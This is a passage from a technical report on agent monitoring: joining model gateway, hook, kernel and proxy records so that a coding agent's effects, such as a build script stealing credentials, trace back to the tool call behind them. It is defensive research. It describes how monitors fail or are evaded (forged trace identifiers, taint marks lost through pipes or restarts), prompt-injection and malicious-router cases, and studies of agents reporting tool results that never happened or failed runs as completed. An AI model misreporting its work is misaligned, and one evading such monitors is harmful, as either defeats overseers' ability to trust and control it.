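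### From the hook to the subprocess

When the harness starts a shell command, it places the trace context in an environment variable called `TRACEPARENT`. This variable includes the span identifier of the execution span of `call_01`. Environment variables are named values that a program normally passes on to the programs it starts, so Bash passes `TRACEPARENT` to Make, which passes it to the build script.

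A test runner with OpenTelemetry support could read `TRACEPARENT` and place its own spans under the call. It would still need the address of a collector (the server that receives telemetry), because Claude Code does not pass its own exporter settings to the programs it starts. Most command-line tools ignore `TRACEPARENT`, but a kernel monitor can read it from outside when each process starts, without any support from the program.

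Tool servers need a different carrier for the identifier. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specifies that `traceparent` can travel under its usual name in a message's `_meta` field. According to *Distributed Tracing For MCP*, a conference talk abstract on Sessionize, the July 2026 version of the protocol standardised this. The field helps only if both the client and the server use it. By default they produce separate traces, according to Langfuse, which makes tracing software.

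### From the subprocess to the egress proxy

The trace context usually stays in environment variables. The altered build script starts `curl`, which inherits `TRACEPARENT` but doesn't copy it into its requests. Even if it did, a proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic couldn't read the header inside the encrypted connection.

One replacement is a network token, a password for the egress proxy that differs for each sandbox or each call. The operator puts it in the proxy address that programs read from their environment. `curl` sends the token when it requests a connection through the proxy, and the proxy logs which token it received. Cowork's inner proxy already checks a similar token, but that token identifies a whole session and is used to reject an attacker's key.

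The operator can also match records by the connection's local port, a number that distinguishes connections from the same machine. If the kernel monitor records that `curl` opened a connection to the proxy from port 48122, and the proxy records a request from port 48122 at that moment, both records describe the same connection. A relay between the sandbox and the proxy breaks this match, because the proxy then records the relay's port. OpenShell avoids the problem because its log entry for a connection contains the process number.

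### Identifiers that untrusted code can copy

The altered build script can read, delete or replace `TRACEPARENT`. If it starts `curl` with the value from an earlier, harmless call, any system that relies on the variable will attribute the theft to that call. A script with access to another call's token could cause the same misattribution at the proxy.

Tracing software generally accepts whatever trace values it receives, because its designers wanted to find slow services and had no reason to expect false ones. Dapr's *W3C trace context overview* describes a typical intermediary, which creates a trace identifier only when a request arrives without one. Model Context Protocol's *Server Context* guarantees that MCP's Ruby library passes trace values from the client through unchanged. This is the right behaviour for a trace, but it means that the value in a server's log is only what the client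 claimed.

In interactive sessions, Claude Code ignores a `TRACEPARENT` that is already in the environment, in case it came from an unrelated job. It accepts the variable in sessions started by another program, so that the agent's work appears inside that program's trace.

A component outside the untrusted code's control should therefore assign the identifier and attach it to events. A proxy can store the caller's `traceparent` as an unverified claim and add an identifier derived from the connection. On the agent's machine, the kernel can do most of this because it assigns process numbers and records which process started which, and an ordinary program can't rewrite those records.

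The variable is still useful at one point, when the harness starts bash for `call_01`. No code from the repository has run in that process yet, so bash receives the `TRACEPARENT` that the harness wrote. A monitor can read it once there, ignore it in every later process, and follow the parent links instead. If the build script then changes the variable, the join is unaffected. This still relies on the harness, which earlier commands could have tampered with if they ran under the same account without a sandbox.

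### Isolation as an identifier

An operator can avoid much of this by running each session in its own sandbox. Every process, file access and connection in the sandbox then belongs to that session, regardless of any session identifier the code reports. If each sandbox also has its own network address, the egress proxy can attribute connections without a token. Isolation also covers work that a command passes to a service in the same sandbox, which process lineage can miss.

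If a whole session runs in one sandbox, the sandbox doesn't distinguish `call_01` from the next call. Using a new sandbox for each call solves this, but each call then has to wait for its sandbox to start. If starting one took half a second, a session with 300 calls would spend two and a half minutes waiting. A full virtual machine could take longer to start.

Shared state is the harder problem because a coding agent often starts a development server in one call and tests it in the next, or installs a package that later calls need. Using a separate sandbox for each call would break this unless the operator moved files and running services between them. Most operators would at least share the project folder, which makes attribution less clear. If the third call plants a script that steals data and the ninth runs it, the operating system will correctly attribute the theft to the ninth call,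 but an investigator needs to find the third.

On Linux, control groups, which the kernel uses to group processes, offer a compromise. New processes automatically join their parent's group. The operator could create one group per call inside a single sandbox, which takes far less time than starting a container and leaves files and services shared. A PreToolUse hook receives the call identifier and can rewrite the command, so it could change `make test` to run through a small wrapper that requests a new group from a privileged service. Code running in the group must not have permission to move itself to another group.

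### A minimal common record

Before joining the logs, the operator has to convert them into one format. The fields below are enough for the `make test` example. The invented values describe the read of the credentials file.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Record identifier | `k-90233` |
| Source | kernel monitor |
| Event time, arrival time | 10:02:36, 10:02:37 |
| Machine, sandbox | laptop 17, sandbox 9c |
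| Session, call, span | empty |
| Process, parent | 502 (started 10:02:36), 412 (started 10:02:14) |
| Local port | empty |
| Event, target, result | open, `/home/dev17/.aws/credentials`, allowed |
| Source of the identifiers | kernel |

The process fields include start times because the kernel reuses process IDs. The last field distinguishes what the kernel or a proxy established from what a program reported without verification, which matters if someone questions the result.

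### The join algorithm

The algorithm first learns how identifiers relate to each other and then uses those relations to find the call for each record.

```
for each record r, in order of arrival:
    if r.id was seen before: skip r
    learn_links(r)
    add r to waiting
    for each w in waiting:
        c = find_call(w)
        if c is known: attach(w, c) and remove w from waiting
        else if w is older than the limit: label w "unjoined"
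```

learn_links(r):
    if r is an execution span:
        call_of[r.span] = r.call
    if r is a process start:
        parent_of[r.process] = r.parent
        if r.parent is a registered harness:
            span_of[r.process] = r.span      # from TRACEPARENT, read once
    if r is a connection in the kernel log:
        remember which process held r.port, and when

find_call(r):
    if r comes from the gateway or a hook: return r.call
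    if r is an execution span: return r.call
    p = r.process
    if r comes from the proxy: p = the process that held r.port at r.time
    while p is known and span_of[p] is empty: p = parent_of[p]
    return call_of[span_of[p]], or "unknown"

attach(r, c):
    if r repeats a message already in c: ignore it
    if r is a routine kernel event:
        add 1 to the count for (program, event, target, result)
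    else: store r in full
```

A harness is "registered" if the operator's launcher recorded its process number when the session began. If harnesses were recognised by program name instead, the build script could start a program called `claude` and it would be accepted as a harness.

When the harness retries a failed model request, the gateway logs two requests, which the harness's telemetry lists as attempts within one span. If the first reply was complete but never reached the harness, the gateway's log contains a tool call that no hook received. The join should keep that call as a proposal that the harness apparently never dispatched. If the model itself proposes `make test` again, perhaps outside the sandbox, the new call has a new identifier and counts as a separate action.

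The same identifier can also reappear without a retry, because a harness that resends its history includes `call_01` in later requests. `attach` keeps the first copy of each message and ignores later copies.

A build can open thousands of source files within one call, producing thousands of kernel events. The algorithm counts identical routine events and stores the rest individually, including refusals, outgoing connections and reads of files on a list of secrets. That list must exist beforehand, because the algorithm would count a read of an unlisted credentials file as routine. The operator can keep the raw events for a few weeks in case an investigator needs them.

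When the harness runs two commands at once, their events overlap in time and share a trace identifier. The algorithm can still separate them by following each event's parents upwards, because each command has its own execution span and its own branch of the process tree. It can't divide the work of a shared service between the commands. If both query a test database that an earlier call started, the algorithm attributes all of the database's file reads to that earlier call.

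**Clock differences.** The algorithm uses time only to match ports, but a reader needs the events in the right order. The call itself limits how far apart two clocks can be. Let *d* be the number of seconds by which the laptop's clock is ahead of the gateway's. The PreToolUse hook can't run before the model's reply has passed the gateway, and the PostToolUse hook must finish before the next request gets there, so

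PostToolUse − next request ≤ *d* ≤ PreToolUse − reply.

Suppose the gateway records the reply at 10:02:13 and the next request at 10:02:39, while the laptop's hooks record 10:02:16 and 10:02:42. Both limits on the clock difference are three seconds, so the laptop's clock is three seconds ahead, apart from rounding error. Delays in the harness or the network would widen the range. Claude Code also numbers its events, but the numbers restart when a new process resumes a session, so Anthropic advises sorting by timestamp and using the numbers only to break ties.

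A program normally exports a span only after the span ends, and Claude Code then sends spans in batches, every five seconds by default. The link between bash and `call_01` may therefore reach the collector more than 30 seconds after the command began. The kernel's records can't be matched to the call until then, so this version of the join can't help block the theft. A wrapper that registers the call before starting the command would make the link available immediately.

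Some records never arrive, so a missing record is weak evidence that something didn't happen. Anthropic warns that killing the process loses any records still in its buffer, and that by default the agent continues without an error if it can't reach the collector. A joined record may also have to stay open after the tool returns, because a background process can produce events for hours.

### The joined record of "make test"

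This example assumes that the operator has turned on tracing and trace propagation, that the kernel monitor now records outgoing connections as well as process starts and file reads, and that the clocks are in sync. The algorithm would produce the following record from the earlier logs, with new invented values for the span and the port.

| Time | Source | Event | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | gateway | developer 17 asks, "Test this repository" | same request as the reply with `call_01` |
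| 10:02:13 | gateway | model proposes `make test` | `call_01` |
| 10:02:13 | hook | harness is about to run `make test` | `call_01` |
| 10:02:13 | kernel | harness (388) starts bash (410) | span `b7ad…` in bash's environment |
| 10:02:13 | kernel | bash starts make (411) | parent 410 |
| 10:02:14 | kernel | make starts the build script (412) | parent 411 |
| 10:02:14 | kernel | build script starts the test runner (413) | parent 412 |
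| 10:02:36 | kernel | `cat` (502) reads the credentials file | parent 412 |
| 10:02:37 | kernel | `curl` (503) connects to the proxy from port 48122 | parent 412 |
| 10:02:37 | proxy | connection to `files.example.net:443` refused | port 48122 |
| 10:02:39 | hook | tool returns "24 tests passed" | `call_01` |
| 10:02:39 | harness telemetry | execution span `b7ad…` ends after 26 seconds | `call_01` |
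| 10:02:39 | gateway | harness reports the result to the model | `call_01` |

An analyst who starts from the refused connection can now trace it through port 48122 to `curl`, up the process tree to bash, and through the span to `call_01` and the developer's request. With the sandbox's record alone, the analyst could only guess that `curl` had attempted the connection.

The fourth row links the other rows in the record. If the company had installed its gateway but left trace propagation at the default, bash would have no `TRACEPARENT`. The kernel and proxy rows would still form a connected tree under the harness, but none of them would contain `call_01`, so the analyst would have to match that tree to a tool call by its time and command text.

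## Joining the records without a shared identifier

An operator whose harness doesn't pass on identifiers has to join the records using evidence they already contain: which process started which, when each event happened, and which names appear in both records. Toyoda and colleagues used such evidence when they matched kernel events by target or by process tree.

### How AgentSight links a reply to its effects

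AgentSight, the monitor that Zheng and colleagues built to close the semantic gap, uses all three kinds of evidence. It runs on the same Linux machine as the agent and needs no change to the harness.

AgentSight starts with the model traffic. The harness encrypts each request before sending it, usually with a shared library such as OpenSSL. AgentSight attaches eBPF probes to the library functions that encrypt and decrypt this traffic, so it can copy the unencrypted prompts and replies without a proxy. A separate program reassembles the streamed replies. Each probe fires inside the process that called the function, so AgentSight can identify which harness received a reply.

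Other probes record process starts, file opens and network connections. A busy computer produces too many of these events to keep, so AgentSight filters them inside the kernel. It follows every process the agent starts, directly or indirectly, and discards events from all others.

AgentSight then links the two streams using process lineage, time and arguments. It uses the process tree to connect an event to the agent, and favours events within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after a model's reply. It also searches subsequent system calls for file names, web addresses or commands from the reply.

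The table applies these signals to `make test`. The delays are invented but consistent with the earlier logs.

| Event | Time after the reply | In the agent's process tree | Within 500 ms | Text appears in the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bash starts with `make test` | 0.2 s | yes | yes | yes |
| make starts | 0.2 s | yes | yes | yes |
| build script starts | 1 s | yes | no | no |
| `cat` reads the credentials file | 23 s | yes | no | no |
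| `curl` connects to the outside host | 24 s | yes | no | no |

Only process lineage connects the theft to the agent. Time and arguments help at the top of the process tree, where they match bash to one tool call. Every process descended from bash is then attributed to that call, so a wrong match misattributes the whole branch. Zheng and colleagues don't explain what AgentSight does when the three signals disagree. If it required all three to match, it would not link the theft to the agent.

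Finally, AgentSight merges the linked events into a structured log and prompts a second model to review it as a security analyst would. The review runs separately from the agent, so it doesn't delay or block actions. Mistakes in the links also affect the review. If the log attributes `curl` to the wrong call, the second model will compare the connection with the wrong request.

### What AgentSight's tests measured

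Zheng and colleagues timed Claude Code on three tasks, running each task three times with AgentSight and three times without. AgentSight added 3.4% to the time for understanding a repository, 4.9% for writing code and 0.4% for compiling, an average of 2.9%. The code-writing figure comes from a difference of 1.1 seconds on a task of about 23 seconds, and a model's response time could easily vary by that much.

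In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on their own machine, with similar tasks and five runs of each. They measured overheads of 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7% for AgentSight. The average is again 2.9%, but this time reading the repository had a higher overhead than writing code. The overall overhead therefore looks small, but the figures for single tasks aren't precise enough to rank the tasks.

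In the staged prompt injection, where a hidden web page led the agent to send out the list of user accounts, AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, which a person or a model can read much more easily. The second model gave the trace a high-confidence attack score and flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its stated goal. The test doesn't show how many of the links were correct, or how often the second model would flag ordinary work as an attack.

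That attack was also easier to link than `make test`, because the model itself issued the harmful command, so its text was available to match. AgentSight could still catch the altered build script, since its log would show a request to run tests alongside a read of a credentials file and a connection to an unknown host. But the second model would have to determine whether the tests needed those credentials.

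Zheng and colleagues write that their signals together "definitively establish causal relationships". This claim is too strong for a method that relies partly on timing, and they report no test in which the true links were known in advance.

### Why time windows become ambiguous

A short time window misses effects that occur late in a tool call. *TraceLab* (2026), an analysis of coding agent workloads, found that 70% of Claude's tool calls finished within a second, while the 4.9% that ran for more than a minute accounted for 92% of total tool time. A half-second window therefore excludes most of the time in which a tool could read a file or open a connection.

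Even the start of a command can fall outside the window. If the user takes ten seconds to approve `make test`, bash starts ten seconds after the reply. A slow security check before dispatch has the same effect.

Widening the window lets in more unrelated calls. Suppose that such calls start at random moments, independently of each other, at an average rate of *r* per second. Divide a window of *w* seconds into *n* equal slices. When *n* is large, the chance that one slice contains no unrelated call is about 1 − *rw*/*n*, so the chance that all of them are empty is (1 − *rw*/*n*)^*n*. This approaches exp(−*rw*) as *n* grows, which gives

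chance of at least one rival = 1 − exp(−*rw*).

With two calls a second and a half-second window, *rw* is 1 and the chance is 63%. The table illustrates other values, using assumed rates rather than measurements of any agent.

| Unrelated calls per second | 0.1 s window | 0.5 s window | 3 s window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 5% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 22% | 78% |
| 2 | 18% | 63% | more than 99% |

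A rival makes a match ambiguous but not necessarily wrong. If the monitor chose at random among all the candidates, it would be right with probability (1 − exp(−*rw*))/(*rw*). At a rate of two calls a second, this is 91% for the shortest window and 63% for the half-second one. (The second figure equals the chance of a rival only because *rw* happens to be 1.)

Checking process lineage eliminates many candidate matches. Agents with separate harness processes have separate process trees, so running many agents on one server isn't necessarily a problem. The remaining candidates are calls under the same harness, for instance from sub-agents that share its process.

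Those calls often arrive in batches, which breaks the formula's assumption that they are independent. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) counted the tool calls of agents that write formally verified code. In turns where the agent searched a mathematics library, GPT-5.4 issued three searches at once 77% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 issued two at once 82% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite never issued more than one call per turn. No model submitted two pieces of code in the same turn, so batching seems to depend on the tool as well as on the model. When a harness runs a batch in parallel, almost every call in it could be mistaken for another, even if the agent makes few calls at other times.

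### Leaving a record unmatched

A monitor can leave a record unlinked when it finds several candidates. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) describes a tool that links a command to a process only if exactly one process fits. A process fits if its program name or its arguments agree with the command. By default, ExecWeave searches for up to three seconds after the command appears in the agent's records, and it stops earlier if the call ends or another command begins.

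A wrong link can do more harm than a missing one because it attributes one agent's action to another, so ExecWeave marks every link of this kind as inferred and doesn't treat it as proof of cause. It also grades the evidence behind each finding and rates the finding no higher than its weakest link. An analyst can then distinguish a file access that a system call trace assigned to a process from a command that merely started at about the right time.

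In Wong and Chen's tests with constructed event streams, ExecWeave left ambiguous cases unlinked, as intended. A version that always chose the nearest process made false links. But ExecWeave also made false links when the researchers removed the true process from the records and left one similar process, because the match then looked unique.

ExecWeave's portable collector can miss short-lived processes because it takes a snapshot of running processes at intervals. Wong and Chen tested it with child processes that lived for about 16 milliseconds. The collector found 18 of 30 when it took a snapshot every 20 milliseconds, and none when it took one every half second. In the `make test` example, `cat` needs only a few milliseconds to read a small credentials file, so this collector would probably miss the `cat` process.

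Frequent snapshots also slow down the workload being observed. At the 20-millisecond interval used in several of the tests, a collector inspects the process list 50 times a second, and Wong and Chen's three timed workloads took 62% to 409% longer with the portable collector running. Those workloads did little except handle files and start processes, so an agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model would slow down less. An eBPF monitor like AgentSight's records each process as it starts, which avoids the gap between snapshots, but it can lose events if its buffers fill up.

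### Matching commands and file names

The command text can distinguish calls that start at the same time. If one sub-agent runs `make test` while another runs `git status`, the process arguments show which process belongs to which sub-agent. They don't help if both sub-agents run `make test`.

The text must also reach the program as the model wrote it, and sometimes it doesn't. In *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed 47,828 shell calls from Windows work sessions and compared what the model had written with what the next program received. They focused on calls that seemed likely to change, such as those with long text or pairs of backslashes, and Claude Code's Bash tool altered 12.0% of these. About 2.5% of all the shell calls changed.

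The results are better on Linux, where AgentSight runs. Every command that a harness passed to the shell as a single argument arrived as written, including 161,214 Codex calls from outside developers. Commands are less likely to arrive unchanged when a harness types them into an interactive terminal. Yang and colleagues examined 245 batches of keystrokes that contained a tab or a certain use of an exclamation mark, and the terminal changed 186 of them.

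A simple text comparison can also report a mismatch between commands that a shell treats as identical, for example when they differ only by an optional backslash. In Yang and colleagues' test, string comparison wrongly reported a change in 15 of 35 unchanged pairs. Their method avoids this by comparing how the receiving program interprets each version. A monitor that compares raw strings could likewise reject the correct process.

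Common file names cause false matches. A reply that mentions `package.json` matches any process that opens a file of that name, and most JavaScript projects have one. Full paths narrow the search, but models often write relative paths, which the monitor can resolve only with the command's working directory.

No text comparison would find the theft in `make test`, because the path of the credentials file never appeared in the model's reply.

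### AgentLoupe's labels

Bao and colleagues designed AgentLoupe to trace effects that occur outside the agent's process tree or long after its reply. AgentLoupe labels each model interaction when it happens and propagates the label through the files and processes that the agent touches. A later event already carries the label, so the monitor doesn't have to infer its origin.

Like AgentSight, AgentLoupe reads the model traffic through probes on the encryption library. When it recognises a new, independent prompt, it gives a fresh number to the thread that sent it. The number is the label, and it passes on in these ways:

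- A new process inherits the label of its parent.
- When a labelled process writes to a file, the file receives the label.
- When a process opens or runs a labelled file, the process receives the label.
- When a labelled process sends data through a socket (an endpoint for communication between programs), the label goes with it to the receiving process, if AgentLoupe can observe that process.

AgentLoupe keeps these labels in its own tables, not in the files themselves, and indexes them by the identity of each process, file or socket. A copy of a file on another computer therefore has no label.

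Bao and colleagues tested this with a scheduled job. The agent wrote a script and a system scheduler entry to run it every hour. The scheduler later ran the script outside the agent's process tree, and the script opened a network connection that would have given an attacker control of the machine.

AgentLoupe had labelled both files when the agent wrote them. The scheduler received the label when it opened the files, and so did the process that made the connection. The log's 165 entries linked the connection back to the user's request. AgentSight's process filter would have discarded the scheduler's events, and the delay was far longer than AgentSight's time window.

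That comparison is based on AgentSight's design. Bao and colleagues leave a same-machine comparison in cases like this one to future work. The argument is still convincing, because a monitor can't link events it has discarded.

The label doesn't always identify a single tool call. In this test, one label covered five model interactions, so an investigator would still have to use the time or the text to find the call that created the job. Even so, five interactions are much less to search than an hour of activity on the whole machine.

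In another test, one session wrote a harmful instruction into a file that agents read for guidance. A later session opened the file and followed the instruction after an ordinary request from the user. AgentLoupe connected the two sessions through the file. The same kind of link would let an investigator trace a call that runs a planted script back to the call that planted it.

Labels would also help with the slower version of the `make test` theft, in which the build script copies the credentials into a project file that the developer later publishes. The copy would carry a label from the test run, and the program that published it would receive that label on opening the file. But AgentLoupe couldn't trace the change to the build script if the attacker made it on another computer.

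### The cost of labelling

Over five runs, AgentLoupe added an average of 4.5% to the time taken to understand a repository, 8.0% to write code and 7.7% to compile. With labelling switched off, leaving only recording, the figures were 1.7%, 3.1% and −0.1%. A monitor can't make a compiler faster, so the negative figure gives an idea of the random variation between runs.

The difference between the two sets is roughly the overhead of passing labels on. It was largest for compiling, at nearly eight percentage points, although that task seldom calls the model. Compilers open many files and start many processes, and AgentLoupe has to check for a label each time.

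Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured how often AgentLoupe applies a label wrongly or fails to apply one. Their evidence that the labels are correct is the two staged cases, in which they knew what the link should be and AgentLoupe found it.

### Agent-Warden's process and file records

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) follows processes and files in a similar way but doesn't read the model traffic. It starts by marking the agent's main process. A child process inherits the mark, a file receives it when a marked process writes to it, and a process receives it by reading a marked file. When a marked child process ends, its parent receives the mark too.

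Each event has a source *s* and a target *x*, and the rules amount to one update:

*x* is marked afterwards if *x* was marked before, or if *s* was marked.

In a write, the process is the source and the file is the target, and in a read these roles are reversed. No event removes a mark, so a process or file stays marked until it ceases to exist or Agent-Warden loses its record of it.

The mark means only that something is connected with the agent. To find out how, an analyst follows the individual events. Agent-Warden sends these to a program outside the kernel, which assembles them into a graph. For `make test`, the graph would link the build script to the harness but not to `call_01`. It also wouldn't include the outgoing connection, because Agent-Warden doesn't yet cover the network.

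AgentLoupe passes on a label when a process opens a file, even if the process never reads any of it. Agent-Warden does so only after the process has successfully read some data. It also keeps the label when a program renames a file, so renaming doesn't hide where the file came from.

One version of Agent-Warden stores its marks in a table indexed by process number. It must carefully remove the entries of dead processes, or a new process with the same number could inherit an old mark. Another version attaches each mark to the kernel's own record of the process or file, and the kernel deletes both together.

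Cui and colleagues tested a chain in which an agent's script wrote and renamed a file, and an independent program read it later. Both versions of the software recorded every expected link in all 30 runs on each of two kinds of processor. This is good evidence that the software follows its rules reliably. It doesn't show that the rules produce few false links, because the researchers didn't report how many there were.

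Cui and colleagues found that Agent-Warden added 0.2% to 3.5% to the running time of a loop that repeatedly started processes and handled files. The test ran without a model, so the figures aren't enough to conclude that Agent-Warden has lower overhead than AgentLoupe.

### Over-tainting

Researchers who study information flow call a label of this kind a taint. Over-tainting occurs when labels spread to things that the original action didn't meaningfully affect. Suppose an agent edits one file in a project, and the developer opens that file in a text editor. Under Agent-Warden's rules, the editor now carries the label, and so does every other file the developer saves with it. The developer's own work then appears connected to the agent.

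Shared files, such as a build cache that every project on the machine reads, can make this worse. If each labelled file led to six more, five rounds would produce 6^5, or 7,776, labelled files. The links would all be accurate in that the data could have flowed that way, but they would no longer help an investigator choose where to look.

Agent-Warden's exit rule adds to the risk. It is meant to keep short-lived helper processes connected to whatever started them, but it marks the parent even if the parent never used the child's output. Cui and colleagues also note that if the original parent has already ended, the mark may go to a system process such as systemd, which starts and manages services on many Linux machines. Under the inheritance rule, every service systemd started afterwards would presumably be marked too.

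AgentLoupe limits how labels spread. An independent prompt starts a new label, and AgentLoupe separately records its connection to the previous one. An older label can't replace a newer one, and a label from one session can't take over a process in another. When AgentLoupe blocks such a transfer, it still logs the connection. Users can also exclude certain files or make labels expire, but a label that expires after a day won't identify a scheduled job that runs once a week.

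The harm from over-tainting depends on how the operator uses the labels. A false label wastes an analyst's time if the labels are only logged, but it stops legitimate work if the system uses them to block actions. ActPlane, the kernel control that Zheng and colleagues built to enforce project rules, also passes labels between processes, files and network connections. It can use them to enforce a rule such as keeping data from a `.env` file off the network. If an ordinary program picked up that label by accident, ActPlane could cut off its connection. ActPlane's labeling also added overhead of 1.9% to agent workloads and up to 8.4% to compiling the Linux kernel.

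### Missed links

The monitor loses labels when data travels by a route it doesn't follow. Agent-Warden doesn't cover pipes, which pass one program's output straight to another, or files that a program maps into its memory. Its file marks also disappear when the machine restarts, and can disappear earlier if the kernel runs short of memory and drops its record of the file. An attacker who knew this could plant a file and wait for a restart to clear its mark.

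AgentLoupe covers sockets, but it can create a label only after it recognises the model traffic. It would create no label for a program that contacts a model through an encryption library without probes.

Content is hardest to trace when it passes through the model itself. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) explains that models paraphrase and combine what they read, which can separate the content from its label. If an agent reads a hostile web page and writes a configuration file in its own words, the file may contain no text that matches the page. The paper also considers distrusting everything derived from an untrusted source, but warns that this could prevent much of an agent's useful work.

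*AgentKernel* (2026) describes the same choice for an agent's memory. If every item from a session receives the session's worst label, no tainted item is labelled clean, but a single excerpt from an untrusted page makes most of the memory unusable. Labelling each item separately keeps more of the memory usable, but an attacker may be able to write text that blurs the boundary between items, so that some receive a cleaner label than they should.

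In the harness, one process reads all the inputs and starts all the commands. A kernel label on that whole process remains however much the agent paraphrases its inputs, but it can't identify which of a hundred inputs led to a particular command.

The table compares the three monitors that follow an agent's effects through the operating system. The last two columns are inferences from the monitors' designs, because there are no published error rates for the links any of them makes.

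| Monitor | How it connects an effect to the agent | Follows a file to a later, unrelated process | Likely false link | Likely missed link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSight | process tree, time and matching text | not described | another call in the same time window | any effect outside the process tree |
| AgentLoupe | label from a model interaction | yes | a program that opened a shared file | model traffic without probes; expired labels |
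| Agent-Warden | mark from the agent's process | yes | a parent that ignored its child's output | pipes, memory-mapped files and the network |

An operator could measure some of these errors by turning on trace propagation for a set of ordinary sessions, hiding the identifiers from the monitor, and comparing the monitor's links with those recorded by the identifiers, as used in the previous join. The test should include simultaneous calls, slow approvals and unrelated work by the developer. It wouldn't cover scheduled jobs or files that another program reads later, because the trace identifier doesn't follow those either. To test those, the operator would have to plant chains with a known origin, as Bao and colleagues did, and also count the labels that appear on anything outside those chains.

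## What agreement and disagreement between the records show

After joining the records, an operator can look for actions that are missing from one of them and for actions that appear in all three in different forms. Neither kind of mismatch proves an attack, because hooks fail to load, developers refuse commands and Windows drops quotation marks. Anyone who investigates every mismatch will spend most of the time on bugs.

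### Patterns of presence and absence

The table shows which of the three observation points recorded an action, and splits the case where all three did by what the records contain. It omits the case where none did, because comparing records cannot reveal that action. "Yes" under "Sandbox" means that a kernel monitor or an egress proxy recorded an effect.

| Gateway | Hook | Sandbox | Innocent explanation | Hostile explanation |
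|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | no | the reply never reached the harness, or the harness discarded the call | someone disabled the hook, and the effect happened on a remote server |
| yes | yes | no | a person or another hook refused the call, or the tool changed only memory | someone stopped the monitor or flooded it with events |
| yes | no | yes | the hook never loaded or doesn't match this tool | the agent or a script removed the hook |
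| no | yes | no | the developer used a personal key that bypasses the gateway, then refused the call | an intermediary inserted a call, and the hook stopped it |
| no | yes | yes | the developer used a personal key | an intermediary inserted a call, and it ran |
| no | no | yes | the harness's own housekeeping, or an old background process | a planted script, a scheduled job or a hook from an untrusted repository |
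| yes | yes | yes, but the arguments differ | a hook rewrote the command, or the shell altered it | someone tampered with the call on the way |
| yes | yes | yes, with effects far beyond the command | the tests need credentials and a network | an altered build script |
| yes | yes | yes, and everything matches | ordinary work | injected text steered the agent |

Some gaps in the hook log come from the design of the harness. According to Anthropic, a call to Claude Code's EndConversation tool skips both tool hooks, so even a complete hook log doesn't include it. A denied call can also leave traces in the kernel log. When several hooks match one call, Claude Code runs all of them to the end before it merges their results, so a hook that starts a program does so even if another hook denies the call. The monitor then records a new process right after the denial, although the denied command never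 ran.

### A proposal that never ran

An agent can report the result of a tool call that never happened. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) tested 13 models with simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. Between 0% and 42.5% of runs ended with such a report, depending on the model, and Gurram treats these figures as lower bounds.

Much of the problem came from the harness. In 462 of the 469 proprietary-model runs without a tool call, the model wrote an action and a final answer in the same reply. The harness accepted the answer and ended the run without executing the action. It also parsed actions from plain text. One model issued tool calls in 61% of runs with this method but in 93.5% through a native tool-call interface, so the rates are weak evidence of how Claude Code or Codex behaves.

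The next model request helps distinguish the possible causes. If a person or a hook refused the call, the request normally contains the refusal. If it contains a successful result but neither the hook nor the kernel monitor recorded anything, then either records are missing or the result is false. The agent's closing message is poor evidence. In one set of tests by Yang and colleagues, agents reported 665 of 949 failed runs as completed.

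### An execution without a proposal

A kernel monitor records a lot of activity that no model proposed, such as the files that harnesses write when they start. Toyoda and colleagues ran each configuration once before the run they counted, because those startup writes would otherwise have caused guardscope's check for leftover events to fail.

Guardscope reports unmatched events, so on a developer's laptop it would flag the developer's own work. Starting with processes whose parent is the harness helps, because the developer's terminal has a different parent. However, that restriction misses the scheduled job that Bao and colleagues staged, which ran outside the agent's process tree, so an operator worried about planted jobs also needs labels on files.

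### A call that changed on the way

The gateway and the PreToolUse hook should record the same arguments under the same call identifier. A hook may then rewrite the call, which Anthropic's Agent SDK also supports. The rewrite is easy to recognise in Claude Code because the PostToolUse hook receives the command that ran, so an operator can compare the two hook records without consulting the gateway.

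A difference between the gateway's copy and the PreToolUse copy has fewer innocent explanations, because something between the two must have altered the reply. It could be an LLM API router, a service that offers several model providers behind a single address. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that a router decrypts the traffic, and that the agent can't tell whether the response it received is the provider's original or a substitute.

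Liu, Shou and colleagues tested 28 paid and 400 free routers for *Your Agent Is Mine* (2026). One paid router and eight free ones injected malicious code. Two used triggers to evade detection, so a short trial could miss a malicious router.

Whether the records expose the tampering depends on where the router is. If it is between the gateway and the harness, the gateway records the provider's version and the hook records the altered one. If it is between the gateway and the provider, the altered reply reaches the gateway first and all three records agree. A company that buys model access through a router would probably have the second arrangement. To detect tampering there, it would need a signed copy of the reply from the provider, but Liu and colleagues found that no provider enforced cryptographic integrity between client and model.

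An agent can't be relied on to notice that its tool call was changed after the model wrote it. Gurram made such a change to one argument in an agent's first tool call, for example replacing London with Manchester. Over 1,085 pairs of runs, this raised the share of wrong final answers from 52.4% to 74.5%. In 286 pairs the answer went from right to wrong, and in 157 of those the agent never repeated the call with the correct argument. The models were mostly small or old, and newer models may recover more often.

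Calls can also change between the hook and the process. In the sessions that Yang and colleagues replayed, every call of at least 8,000 characters made through Claude Code's Bash tool on Windows changed. Calls that lost backslashes were harder to notice, because 80.7% of them ran the wrong command without any reported error. A mismatch between the hook and process records is therefore most likely a bug on Windows, but should be investigated more closely on Linux, where such changes are rarer.

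Tool servers alter text too. One server that fetches web pages turned a backslash in an address into a slash and reported success.

### Effects far beyond the stated command

The commands `make test` and `npm install` contain almost no information about what they will do, so most of their effects go beyond what the command states. Attacks may not involve an unusually large number of files, processes or connections.

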